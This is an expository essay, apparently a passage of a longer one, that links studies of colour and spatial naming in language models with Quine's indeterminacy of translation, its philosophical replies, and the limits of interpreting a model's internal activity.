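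Networks can also communicate successfully about colours without grouping them as people do. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained networks on English colour names and then had them play a game in which one network named a colour and another picked it out of three. The networks did well, but *green* came to cover an irregular, scattered region. Human colour categories are usually close to convex, so any colour between two greens is also green. The researchers measured convexity by taking the smallest convex region containing everything a network called green and calculating what share of that region it called green. When a speaker network played with 5 or 30 listeners, its categories became more convex, perhaps because it could no longer rely on private conventions with a single partner.

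### Models naming the same colours

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name each of the 330 chips by choosing from a list of English colour words. They described each chip to text-only models by its sRGB values, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen needs to display it. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to the naming pattern of English speakers. Many others did not, including the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

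Two models, Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, grouped the colour chips in ways closer to some World Color Survey languages with very little written text than to English. Their categories were within the range found in human languages but were still wrong for the English words.

For the models that also accepted images, replacing the numbers with a coloured square helped the smaller ones but not the larger ones, and sometimes made the larger ones worse. All the models did badly with CIELAB coordinates, even though CIELAB is closer to human perception than sRGB. Colour names probably appear next to sRGB codes far more often than next to CIELAB coordinates in web text. If so, a model could produce the right names by learning which codes go with which words.

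Imel and Zaslavsky used made-up words to test whether the models were only repeating familiar English categories. They showed a model examples such as "Features: [0.73, 0.13, 0.20]" with the label "Tovo", without mentioning colour. The labels were random at first. The model then labelled all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. When people did this in an earlier experiment, they turned random labels into systems like those of real languages. The four models tested also moved towards efficient and more human-like groupings, though only Gemini covered the range of complexity found in human languages.

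So the models weren't just repeating English names. Gemini's categories were also more efficient and more human-like than those of a standard clustering method, which produces tidy categories by grouping similar numbers. However, Gemini may have recognised the numbers as colour codes. In a further test, the researchers used circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini had difficulty when it received the circles as pairs of numbers, so the researchers gave it pictures instead, and it formed regular categories. They suggest that it had difficulty with the numbers because text on the web contains nothing to connect them with what the circles look like.

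The other three models ended up with simpler vocabularies than many human languages have. More generally, *From Tokens to Thoughts* reports that language models broadly agree with human category boundaries but compress more than people do and miss finer distinctions.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested models that take both images and text. On the 111 most typical colour chips, the models' names matched people's 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, agreement was 64% to 83%, but this was measured against two mathematical models of human naming, so some of the apparent errors may come from those mathematical models.

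The researchers also let the models name 957 colours freely. GLM-4.1V used "blue" for a wide range of colours that Qwen2.5 divided into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". All the models shared 21 colour words in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. French speakers have plenty of colour words, so the difference probably comes from the training data and from which models were compared.

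Two further experiments showed that the names depended on more than the colour. When the researchers kept the image-processing part of a model the same but changed the size of the language part, from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the model used different colour words. The models also gave the same colour different names on different objects. People sometimes do this too, so it is an error only if speakers name the colours of those objects differently from the model. All the models were small compared with today's leading ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

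### Colour inside the models

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested whether names for similar colours produce similar internal activity in language models. They used names that people had given to known colours, and most of the models had never processed images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most scores were no higher than about 0.2. In Gemma 2 9B, English names that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached 0.40 at best, while names without one, such as "dull teal", reached 0.10.

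The models' colour patterns for different languages resembled each other much more closely, with scores of 0.56 to 0.71 at the input, though these fell in later layers. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people write about colour, which is partly shared across languages, rather than how colours look. They may well be right, but the test exaggerates the difference. A model that reads "dark green" has the same activity whichever dark green the person saw, so even a model with perfect knowledge of colour couldn't score 1. Simple probes could also classify colours as warm or cool from one model's activity with 96.7% accuracy.

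Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, examined eleven vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into numbers. As the human standard they used a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can be partly "red" and partly "dark red". An encoder could match this standard simply because it registers how far apart colours are. To remove that part of the agreement, they calculated a partial correlation:

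*p* = (*r*ₘₕ − *r*ₘ𝒹 *r*ₕ𝒹) / √((1 − *r*ₘ𝒹²)(1 − *r*ₕ𝒹²))

Here *r*ₘₕ is the correlation between the encoder and human naming, *r*ₘ𝒹 between the encoder and plain colour distance, and *r*ₕ𝒹 between human naming and plain colour distance. If these were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for example, *p* would be only 0.09, and nearly all the apparent agreement with people would come from colour distance.

All eleven encoders scored similarly on ordinary measures of how well they separated colour categories. On *p*, two encoders trained to fill in missing parts of images scored 0.46 and 0.47, and none of the others exceeded 0.28. One trained on images with captions scored about zero, yet the caption-trained encoders were best at registering the colour of the main object in a photograph. An encoder can therefore contain the information needed to name an object's colour without arranging colours the way people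 do.

### Spatial words with the pictures removed

In *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash label the 71 spatial drawings and 149 other scenes in 23 languages. For each scene, they gave the model a picture, the names of the two objects and a spatial word in English (or a Chinese word when it had to answer in English). They instructed it to answer as a native speaker would rather than translate.

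Li and colleagues had answers from at least 13 speakers of each of seven languages. They gave a label one point if any of those speakers had used it for that drawing, and they also calculated a graded score, the share of speakers who had used it. They had only one speaker for each language in a larger group of 21. They then ran the whole test again without the pictures.

| Comparison with speakers | With pictures | Without pictures |
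|---|---|---|
| At least one speaker agrees, 7 languages | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of speakers who agree, 7 languages | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| The only speaker agrees, 21 languages | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Speakers disagree so much that even giving the most common answer for every drawing would score well below 1, so a graded score of 0.48 is not as low as it looks. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the model was within 0.15 of the highest possible score.

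The model did less well in Spanish and Korean. In Spanish it used *en* for 41 of the 71 drawings, while speakers often chose a more specific word, such as *sobre* for the cup on the table or *adentro* ("inside") for the fish in the bowl. In Korean it answered 15 drawings with *-e*, a general marker of location that none of the speakers had used by itself. The Korean answers lowered the first score. The Spanish answers hardly did, and that score stayed above 0.9, because at least one speaker had usually said *en* too. Each use of *en* was defensible, but the model used it too often. A better check would count how many of the 71 drawings each speaker describes with *en* and see whether the model's 41 falls within the speakers' range.

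The results without pictures show that Gemini didn't need the pictures to answer, but they don't rule out that it can identify where the fish is from a picture. Someone who reads "fish", "bowl" and "in" can supply the Spanish word without seeing the scene, because fish are usually in bowls and *in* already gives the answer away. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures contributed little if anything. The source of the labels matters less for their purpose of choosing scenes and languages for later studies with people. But a high score on this test can't establish that a model's *inside* is a response to one thing being inside another.

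### A control for what a label rests on

To find out, a researcher can test cases where the possible sources of the label would lead to different answers. This requires three versions of the fish and the bowl, shown here with the answer expected from each source.

| Picture | English word supplied | Answer from the picture | Answer from the object names | Answer from the English word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
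| Fish in the bowl | "in" | inside | inside | inside |
| Fish beside the bowl | "in" | outside | inside | inside |
| Fish in the bowl | "outside" | inside | inside | outside |

Only the first row resembles the original test, and in that row all three sources lead to the same answer. If a model gives the answers in the third column across many such scenes, it is using the pictures.

A simpler version leaves out the English words and shows the model both pictures with the same two object names. The model passes only if both of its labels match what speakers say. A model that ignores the pictures receives the same information both times, so when speakers use different words for the two pictures, it can get at most one label right, even if it knows where fish usually are.

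Some of the material for this already exists, since fifteen of the scenes that Li and colleagues added are altered versions of the old drawings. In some, the relation no longer holds, as with a fish outside its bowl. In others, the two objects swap roles, so the question is where the table is instead of where the cup is. The swapped scenes are a weaker control because the object names swap roles too, and a model could infer from the text alone that a table is usually under a cup.

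Ten Chinese speakers and seven English speakers also labelled the new scenes. The most common label matched the designers' intended one for 37 of the 42 scenes in Chinese and 33 in English. The model should therefore be scored against the speakers' answers, including where they misread the drawing or saw it differently.

To detect whether a model is translating from English, the researcher needs pairs of scenes that English describes with the same word and the other language separates, such as the ring and the phone in the Korean example. A model that starts from "on" can't choose the Korean verb from that word alone. It might still pick the right verb from "ring" and "finger", so the test also needs unusual scenes, such as a ring hanging from a fingertip on a thread.

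For colours, the equivalent test is to show the model a picture of a blue banana. If the model calls it yellow, it is relying on the object rather than the colour shown. A model that names colour squares correctly but fails when the same colours appear on unfamiliar shapes has learned something narrower than the meaning of the colour word. In each case the researcher should also ask speakers the same question, since they may not all call a bluish-green banana blue.

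## Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate, and the replies

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that linguists could translate one language into another in conflicting ways, and that no fact would make one translation right and the others wrong. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. On his view, it would hold even if speakers of the two languages sorted every picture alike and accepted matching sentences in every situation anybody could describe. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates two claims in the thesis. The first is that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data, and the second is that there is no fact about which of them is correct. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

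### Starting from nothing

Quine imagined a linguist who has to learn a language without an interpreter, a dictionary or any related language to help her. He called this radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

The linguist would not get far by just listening for more examples. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer them one at a time, so she can't tell that a speaker who said "Rabbit" would also have accepted "Animal". To find out, she has to ask speakers whether they accept a given sentence in situations she chooses, as fieldworkers do in elicitation.

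To do this, she has to recognise yes and no. If speakers answer her with "Evet" or "Yok", she can repeat their own remarks back to them, and the word they reply with is probably "yes". George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, sees a difficulty here that he thinks Quine can't solve. Quine's evidence consists of assent and dissent, and he insists that it be publicly observable, so assent can't be a private state of agreement. Quine once suggested identifying assent with activity in the muscle fibres, but people recognise a yes without observing that activity.

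The linguist also needs to know what prompted the answer. A speaker who believes that somebody is out tracking a giraffe will say yes all day when asked whether somebody is, whatever is in front of him. His answer to "Gavagai?" should change from no to yes when a rabbit appears. Quine called all the stimulations that would prompt a yes, together with all those that would prompt a no, the sentence's stimulus meaning. He counted patterns of light reaching the eye as the stimulations, rather than rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would also get a yes.

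Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, quotes Quine's list of what the linguist can settle in this way. She can translate observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which speakers judge alike when they witness the same scene. She can translate words for "not", "and" and "or". A word means "not", for example, if adding it to a short sentence changes speakers' answers from yes to no and from no to yes. She can also recognise sentences that speakers accept whatever happens, and tell whether two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for a speaker even when she can't translate either.

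For everything else, she relies on what Quine called analytical hypotheses. She cuts sentences into recurring pieces, pairs the pieces with English words and constructions, and uses the pairings to translate sentences she can't check against a scene. The result is a manual, consisting of a dictionary and a grammar, that gives an English translation for every sentence of the language. Quine claimed that a second linguist could write a manual that fitted equally well with every answer speakers would give in every situation, yet translated countless sentences in ways the first linguist would reject.

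"Gavagai" shows how two translation manuals can differ and still fit the same answers. The word might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at them all. The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" She can conclude from a yes that the word means the whole rabbit only if she has already translated "is the same as", and a different translation of that phrase makes the same answer correct for parts.

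| "Gavagai" | "Is the same as" | Ear and foot of one rabbit | Ears of two rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | yes | no |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same rabbit as | yes | no |

### Theories, words and whole sentences

Quine distinguished indeterminacy from ordinary underdetermination. A physicist's evidence may fit two hypotheses about a hidden part of nature, but Quine held that a clear hypothesis is still either true or false. There was likewise a fact to find about *kangaroo*, and the evidence from the cows helped to reveal it.

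The rival translations of "gavagai" illustrate what Quine called the inscrutability of reference. On every translation, the sentence "Gavagai!" is used to say that a rabbit is there. The translations differ only in what the word "gavagai" refers to. In his later book *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine calls the claim that reference is inscrutable "trivial and indisputable". He adds that "gavagai" became the emblem of his indeterminacy thesis, although he hadn't coined it to illustrate the strong form of that thesis.

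In the strong form of Quine's thesis, which concerns whole sentences, two manuals would translate one sentence into English sentences that nobody could use interchangeably, and one of these might even be true and the other false. Quine had no example from a real language, because nobody is likely to translate the same language from scratch twice, but he mentions two artificial examples, by Massey and Levy. In Massey's, a translator renders every sentence by its opposite, replaces "and" with "or", and takes speakers to be denying what they seem to assert. Somebody who says "It's cold and it's wet" is then denying "It isn't cold or it isn't wet", which is equivalent to asserting the original sentence. Quine thought the switch from asserting to denying was gratuitous, and preferred Levy's example, which uses measurement in unusual geometries. In a well-known case of this general kind, two physicists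 agree on all their measurements, but one says that space is curved and the other says that it is flat and that measuring rods change length as they move.

### A proof with three objects

Quine and his student Donald Davidson used a short proof of the inscrutability of reference. They assigned every object a stand-in, then reinterpreted all the names and predicates to match (Nimtz 2005, *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*).

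Take a world that contains only a rabbit called Flo, a cat called Tab and a stone called Rocky. The rabbit and the cat are furry, and the cat is watching the rabbit. Let the cat stand in for the rabbit, the stone for the cat, and the rabbit for the stone.

| Expression | Standard reading | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flo | the rabbit | the cat |
| Tab | the cat | the stone |
| Rocky | the stone | the rabbit |
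| is a rabbit | true of the rabbit | true of the cat |
| is furry | true of the rabbit and the cat | true of the cat and the stone |
| watches | true of the cat and the rabbit, in that order | true of the stone and the cat, in that order |

"Flo is furry" is true on both readings, because "is furry" applies to the rabbit on the standard reading and to the cat on the rival one. "Rocky is furry" is false on both, and "Tab watches Flo" is true on both.

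This works for every sentence. Write *f* for the assignment of stand-ins, so that *f*(rabbit) = cat. If a name stands for *x* on the standard reading, it stands for *f*(*x*) on the rival one. If a predicate applies to the set *P*, it now applies to the set of stand-ins of the things in *P*, written *f*[*P*]. No two objects share a stand-in, so

*x* is in *P* exactly when *f*(*x*) is in *f*[*P*]

Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and the same reasoning covers "watches", with pairs in place of single objects. "Flo is Tab" stays false because different objects have different stand-ins. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because those values depend only on the truth values of the parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep theirs. Every object is the stand-in of exactly one object, and an object satisfied a description before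 exactly when its stand-in satisfies it now.

Three names can be matched to three objects in six ways. One is the original matching, so the other five are rival readings. With ten of each, there would be 3,628,799 rival readings.

Nimtz accepts that meaning involves more than which sentences happen to be true, and so extends the procedure to every possible situation. If somebody shaved the cat, "is furry" would apply only to the rabbit on the standard reading and only to the cat on the rival one, and "Tab is furry" would become false on both. In effect, the rival "is furry" means "is the stand-in of something furry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example that "Rome" could refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome if "is a city in Italy" applied to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. In Quine's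 own example, "Tabitha" could name the entire universe except for the cat.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on what else fixes reference. Nimtz argues that even someone who accepts Quine's view that meaning comes entirely from verbal behaviour has to recognise that people's use of some sentences causally depends on a particular part of the scene in front of them. If someone carries away Flo the rabbit, speakers stop saying that Flo is here, but carrying away the cat makes no such difference. This dependence rules out all but rather exceptional assignments of stand-ins.

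In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine holds that the causal link belongs to the whole sentence. "There's a rabbit" remains tied to the same stimulation however we reinterpret the word "rabbit". That is consistent, but it seems arbitrary to let causes help fix what a sentence means and then ignore them for a word that occurs in hundreds of such sentences.

Nimtz's reply doesn't work against rabbit parts and stages. Williams (2007) points out in *Gavagai again* that these are exactly where the rabbits are, so whatever is causally connected to a rabbit is typically connected to them too. But the proof doesn't cover rabbit parts, because a rabbit has many parts and so no assignment can pair rabbits with their parts one to one. Quine therefore has a proof for readings that causal connections make implausible, but needs a separate argument for those they can't rule out.

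### Readings that fail in longer sentences

Gareth Evans looked for such failures in 1975 by combining words. Suppose "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, and a speaker is looking at a brown rabbit with one white foot. He will not call it a white gavagai. Williams sets out three things that "white" might apply to, all of which lead to trouble:

- If "white" applies to white things, the foot is a white gavagai, and the speaker should have accepted the phrase.
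- If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white gavagai" comes out right but "white house" comes out wrong.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, the foot counts again, because parts of the foot are parts of a white thing.

On the first option, this one rabbit would make both "there is a white gavagai" and "there is a gavagai that isn't white" true. A speaker for whom the word means "rabbit" would accept both sentences only if there were at least two rabbits. Jerry Fodor added a similar case. A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of a rabbit and, if a whole counts as one of its own parts, also an undetached part of an ear. So if the words translated as "rabbit" and "ear" both apply to undetached parts, speakers should agree that both words apply to the ear.

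Quine's defenders, including Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, reply that a translator can always adjust the translation further. She could treat "white gavagai" as a unit that means "part of a rabbit that is white overall". This would fit the answers, but the grammar becomes more complicated with each adjustment. Evans thought simplicity was a constraint on any theory of meaning. Quine comes close to agreeing in *Pursuit of Truth*, where he says that attributing an unduly complicated grammar to speakers would be "bad psychology", because they had to be able to learn the language. If so, the complications are evidence against the rabbit-part translation.

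The translation "rabbit stage" works better. Evans doubted that it could handle the past tense, since a stage that exists only now can't have been running earlier. Williams answers with a theory from Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, who argue that ordinary persisting things such as candles and rabbits really are stages. On this theory, a present stage "was running" if a suitably related earlier stage was running. Nobody could tell from the way Sider and Hawley talk about rabbits in the garden that they disagree with other philosophers about what a rabbit is.

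### Whether there is a fact to find

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had only restated the problem of induction, that any set of data fits more than one theory. People don't conclude from this that there are no facts about trees, and Chomsky saw no more reason to conclude that there are no facts about meanings. Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the point, because translation would remain indeterminate even if we knew the whole truth about nature.

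Quine argued for this with an example on a larger scale. Suppose that two translators both accept a physical theory A and know of a different theory B that makes exactly the same predictions. They are translating another community's physics and have matched all of the community's observation sentences with their own. One translator takes the community to believe A, and the other takes it to believe B. Even if A is true, the translators can't determine which theory the speakers hold from anything the speakers would say or do in any observable situation.

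Robert Kirk objected that this doesn't yet show that there is no fact about which translation is correct. That follows only if matching observation sentences covers all the facts about translation, which is close to what Quine set out to prove. The objection seems right, since the conclusion depends on Quine's premise that nothing in meaning goes beyond observable behaviour.

George explains why the premise seemed obvious to Quine. When we say that a man is a child's father, we may be wrong about a hidden biological relation. Quine thought that "Smith's word refers to rabbits" was a different sort of claim, meaning only that a manual that fits all the behaviour pairs Smith's word with our word "rabbits". If two manuals both fit perfectly, then on his view there is no further question about which is right.

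Quine supported the premise by observing that children learn language from what other people observably do, and that others correct them on the same basis. But a child can learn from behaviour and still end up with something more definite than the behaviour shows. Quine compared speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outward shape, with quite different branches inside. The shape stands for observable behaviour, and Quine held that there is nothing more to meaning than that. Someone who thinks that linguistics studies the mind will answer that its subject is the internal structure, which the branches represent.

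Other critics, including Simon Blackburn and John Searle, object that if Quine's argument were right, people would not know what they themselves mean. Quine answers that in one's own language, "rabbit" trivially refers to rabbits. He holds that reference becomes a substantial question only when we translate one person's words into another's.

### Natural meanings and natural learners

In 1974 David Lewis tried to reduce the indeterminacy by listing six constraints, including that speakers usually try to say what they believe and that the rules for their sentences should be reasonably simple. He still thought that either interpretation of "gavagai" could be part of a good grammar. Hilary Putnam then argued that more constraints wouldn't help, because each one is another sentence in our theory, and we could reinterpret its words along with all the others.

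Lewis answered that some meanings are more eligible than others because they correspond to real similarities between things. For example, Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to green things before a chosen future date and to blue things after it. Everyone's use of "green" so far fits "grue" equally well, but green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green. Lewis's answer to Putnam is that this resemblance is a feature of the world, not another sentence that needs interpreting.

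Lewis's appeal to natural classes is a plausible way to exclude "grue" and the furry stone. It gives a less convincing reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit stages, because rabbit stages also resemble one another closely. Lewis treated it as a basic fact that some classes are natural. Someone who doubts that naturalness determines what people mean will want an explanation of how it is connected to the speakers.

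Research on children may supply part of the connection. Psychologists have found that young children who hear a new noun for an unfamiliar object tend to take it as a name for the whole object, not for a part or the material, and to extend it to other things of the same shape. In 1960 Quine described a similar preference among linguists, who tend to assume that a short word names the whole rabbit and a longer expression names a part of it. He warned them against mistaking this habit for a law of speech behaviour. If learners share the preference, it is much like a law, and it helps to explain why languages have short words for rabbits.

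Quine could accept all of this. In *Pursuit of Truth* he writes that taking the world to consist of bodies is rooted in innate perceptual similarities, and that exchanging bodies for stand-ins would be gratuitous. He argued only that the exchange is possible. The children's choices count against reading a new word as the name of a material or a part, but they don't show whether it names objects or stages of objects, because a child who picks an object with the right shape also picks a stage with that shape.

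### Charity and the trade-off with belief

Davidson changed the task from radical translation to radical interpretation. His interpreter works out the conditions under which each sentence is true, rather than pairing it with a sentence in another language. For example, she might conclude that "Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when.

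Which sentences a speaker holds true depends on what they mean and on what he believes. If the interpreter knew one, she could work out the other, but at the start she knows neither. Davidson's solution is a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that his beliefs are mostly like her own. When he says "Es regnet" in the rain, she takes him to believe that it is raining. The goal is to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a mistake to him. If he says "Gavagai" when he sees a stuffed rabbit at dusk, it makes more sense to suppose that he mistook it for a live one than that the word also applies to stuffed rabbits.

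Quine had a similar rule. The sillier the beliefs a translation attributes to people, the more likely the translation is wrong. He mentions reports of islanders who call pelicans their half-brothers. A translator can render the word as "half-brother" and attribute a surprising belief to the islanders, or as "half-brother or totem associate" and attribute an ordinary one. For Quine, the objective difference between the cultures is that the islanders have a short sentence they accept for both pelicans and half-brothers, while English has a short word for half-brothers only.

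Davidson gave a similar example, in which a speaker regularly applies the word "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that he means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought either interpretation would do, provided the interpreter stuck to it. He compared the choice to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and concluded that meanings are as real as temperatures.

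The comparison with thermometer scales fits the reinterpretation of "Rome" very well, because a simple rule converts one reading into the other and every sentence keeps its truth value. It fits the emeralds less well, because the two interpreters disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake, while switching thermometer scales never changes whether the soup is hotter than the tea.

### Fieldwork without a shared language

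Some linguists do work without an interpreter or a contact language, by learning the speakers' language and using it to talk to them. *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* traces the history of this practice. Few fieldworkers use it, but its advocates value it highly and have popularized it through demonstrations in which a linguist meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language in front of an audience. Kenneth Pike, whose work Quine cited in 1960, was famous for these. He would hold up things like sticks and leaves, collect words for one and then for several, and act out events with them. In a single session he could obtain a fair amount of vocabulary and grammar.

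This works because the two people have much in common. They see the same objects, notice the same things, and follow each other's gaze and gestures. The speaker knows this is a language lesson and adapts to it. The linguist can change one thing at a time, from one stick to two or from a big leaf to a small one, and can try out a sentence for the speaker to correct. Quine expected all of this, and wrote that empathy guides the linguist from the start as she imagines herself in the speaker's situation as best she can.

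Successful monolingual fieldwork doesn't refute Quine, who never said that translation was impossible in practice. If two translation manuals both fit speakers' behavior perfectly, either would lead to smooth conversation. The fieldwork does show how much the linguist contributes. In Quine's words, she is "bound to impose about as much as" she discovers. It also isn't quite radical translation, since the linguist has usually studied many other languages and knows what kinds of grammar to expect.

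### Where the argument bites

Quine's argument hardly affects claims about when speakers accept a sentence. Every translation manual has to fit those facts, so a linguist who reports that speakers accept "Gavagai" when shown a rabbit and reject it when shown an owl is either right or wrong.

Indeterminacy is harder to dismiss for claims about what the parts of a sentence refer to. The things that cause speakers to say "gavagai" count against its referring to stones, and phrases like "white gavagai" make rabbit parts a poor choice, but neither kind of evidence rules out rabbit stages. The difference between rabbits and rabbit stages matters little in ordinary life, since a gardener who hears "Gavagai!" will want to protect the lettuces in either case. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* concludes that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very high, which seems a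 fair estimate for everyday vocabulary.

Telling an odd meaning from an odd belief is harder, but Quine himself recommends a method in *Pursuit of Truth*. The linguist tries the word in many sentences and compares the answers with those to similar sentences that don't contain it. If the man who calls emeralds blue also calls limes and lawns blue, but otherwise talks about them as everybody does, he uses the word differently. If he calls only emeralds blue, he probably has a false belief about emeralds. An interpreter could insist that he is wrong about the lawns too, but she would then have to explain how he matches green paint so well. Often, then, one sentence doesn't settle whether the meaning or the belief is odd, but further sentences do. Quine thought there was no sharp boundary between misunderstanding a word and having strange opinions, and the case of the islanders' pelicans may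 well fall in between.

The method works worst for theoretical words, because so many of the sentences containing them depend on one another. Physicists once defined momentum as mass times velocity, and relativity replaced that equation for fast-moving objects. This could be described as a change in the meaning of "momentum" or as a discovery about momentum. Quine thought that people would probably call such a revision a change of theory, but that the distinction is of little use in theoretical science.

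Quine gave "Neutrinos lack mass" as an example of a sentence that nobody could translate into a language without physics. Physicists have since discovered that neutrinos do have mass, but they kept the word and regard the change as correcting a mistake about the same particles. A translator who studied the old and new textbooks could instead decide that "neutrino" has one meaning in the old textbooks and another in the new. She could check that choice mainly against other theoretical sentences.

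## Whether seeing inside the model settles its meanings

Linguists can hardly look inside speakers' heads, even if they think, against Quine, that meaning depends on what is there. Researchers who study a language model can read every number in the network, change any of them and run the same sentence again. This evidence decides some questions that behaviour leaves open, but, like behaviour, it can fit several incompatible interpretations.

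### Every physical fact about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, beyond just his behaviour. These facts include Karl's history and the charge of each particle in his body, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. The interpreter must "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires, as expressed in our language and in his, and the conditions under which his sentences are true. Lewis was asking how far the physical facts determine these other facts, not proposing a practical method.

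His six constraints tie these things to one another and to the physical facts. For example, Karl should mostly believe what we would have believed with his evidence, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way he moves. If "Ionlay!" is true in his language when a lion is present, he should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion. The constraints use Karl's evidence, his movements and what he is disposed to say, but almost nothing about the inside of his head. Knowing everything about his brain would therefore help only if some further principle connected brain states with meanings.

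Lewis accepted that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of the words in them. He also expected some indeterminacy where no solution fits every constraint, as with a compulsive thief's confused desires. But he refused to believe that two solutions could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on the speaker's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, it would show that some constraints were still missing. Lewis called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. It is still useful, because it gives an interpreter with two equally good readings a reason to look for another constraint.

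Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added a principle that does concern inner states, and illustrated it with a Texas Instruments calculator. A hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. A defective calculator in the same state also has that number there, even if the state does something different in it. In the same way, what a state of Karl's brain means depends on what it does in people generally. For a language model, the relevant type is less clear. Copies of one model are identical, and models trained from different random starts can store the same information in different places.

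Chalmers replaces Karl's particles with computational facts: a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. From these, the interpreter has to work out what the system believes and aims at. Nearly all of this data is available for a model, though nobody could collect such complete data about Karl. But even a full list of active concepts would not be enough to identify the system's beliefs and goals. If features for killing and for humans are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal or just a description of what somebody else wants.

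The surroundings matter because two identical brains can have beliefs about different things. In an example Lewis borrows from the philosopher Saul Kripke, Pierre has heard that a city called Londres is pretty. The city is London, but Pierre's brain could have been exactly the same if the city he heard about had been Bristol. A model's word "London" presumably refers to London partly because the people who wrote its training text were writing about London, and the weights alone don't record that.

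### Same answers, different steps

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that solve the same puzzle in different ways. Each network reads ten numbers between 1 and 10 and decides whether every number appears exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1 through 10. Another is to look for duplicates, since ten numbers without a duplicate must include every number from 1 to 10. The answers alone don't show which method a network uses.

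Sun and Toneva wrote six such networks by hand, four that sort and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 variants of each. All of them gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. The researchers then measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activity into another's. In each round, they took two networks and checked whether each was closer to a variant of itself than to the other. If *s* is the number of times this was so in *n* rounds, the score is

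1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Two networks that are always closer to their own variants have *s*/*n* = 2 and score 0. If each is closer to its own variant only half the time, *s*/*n* = 1 and the score is 1. The sorting networks had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the networks that checked for duplicates.

A label such as "the third-smallest number" could therefore be right for a state in one network, even if nothing corresponds to it in another network that gives the same answers. The internal activity showed which method each network used, which could not be determined from the answers alone.

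### Turning the axes

Other questions have no answer however much evidence a researcher collects. Suppose that a layer's activity is the list *h* and that the next step multiplies it by the weights *W*. A rotation *R* turns the whole space of activity without stretching it, and *R*ᵀ turns it back, so *R*ᵀ*R* leaves every list as it was. Now change the earlier weights so that they produce *Rh* instead of *h*, and replace *W* with *WR*ᵀ:

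(*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *W*(*R*ᵀ*R*)*h* = *Wh*

The next step gives the same result for every input, so the model's outputs don't change. The following example uses a layer with only two numbers.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on "cat" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Activity on "dog" | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Next weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Result for "cat" | 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10 | 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10 |
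| Result for "dog" | 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.4 × (−4) + 2.2 × 3 = 5 |

Before the rotation, a researcher could say that the first number stands for cats. Afterwards, both numbers respond to both animals.

The rotation changes the results if the model also applies a step that treats each number separately. ReLU, a common step of this kind, sets negative numbers to zero. It leaves (0, 5) unchanged but turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3), so the result for "dog" becomes 6.6 instead of 5. Language models apply such steps to the neurons inside each layer. A researcher can still reorder those neurons without changing the results or, with ReLU, multiply one neuron's activity by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

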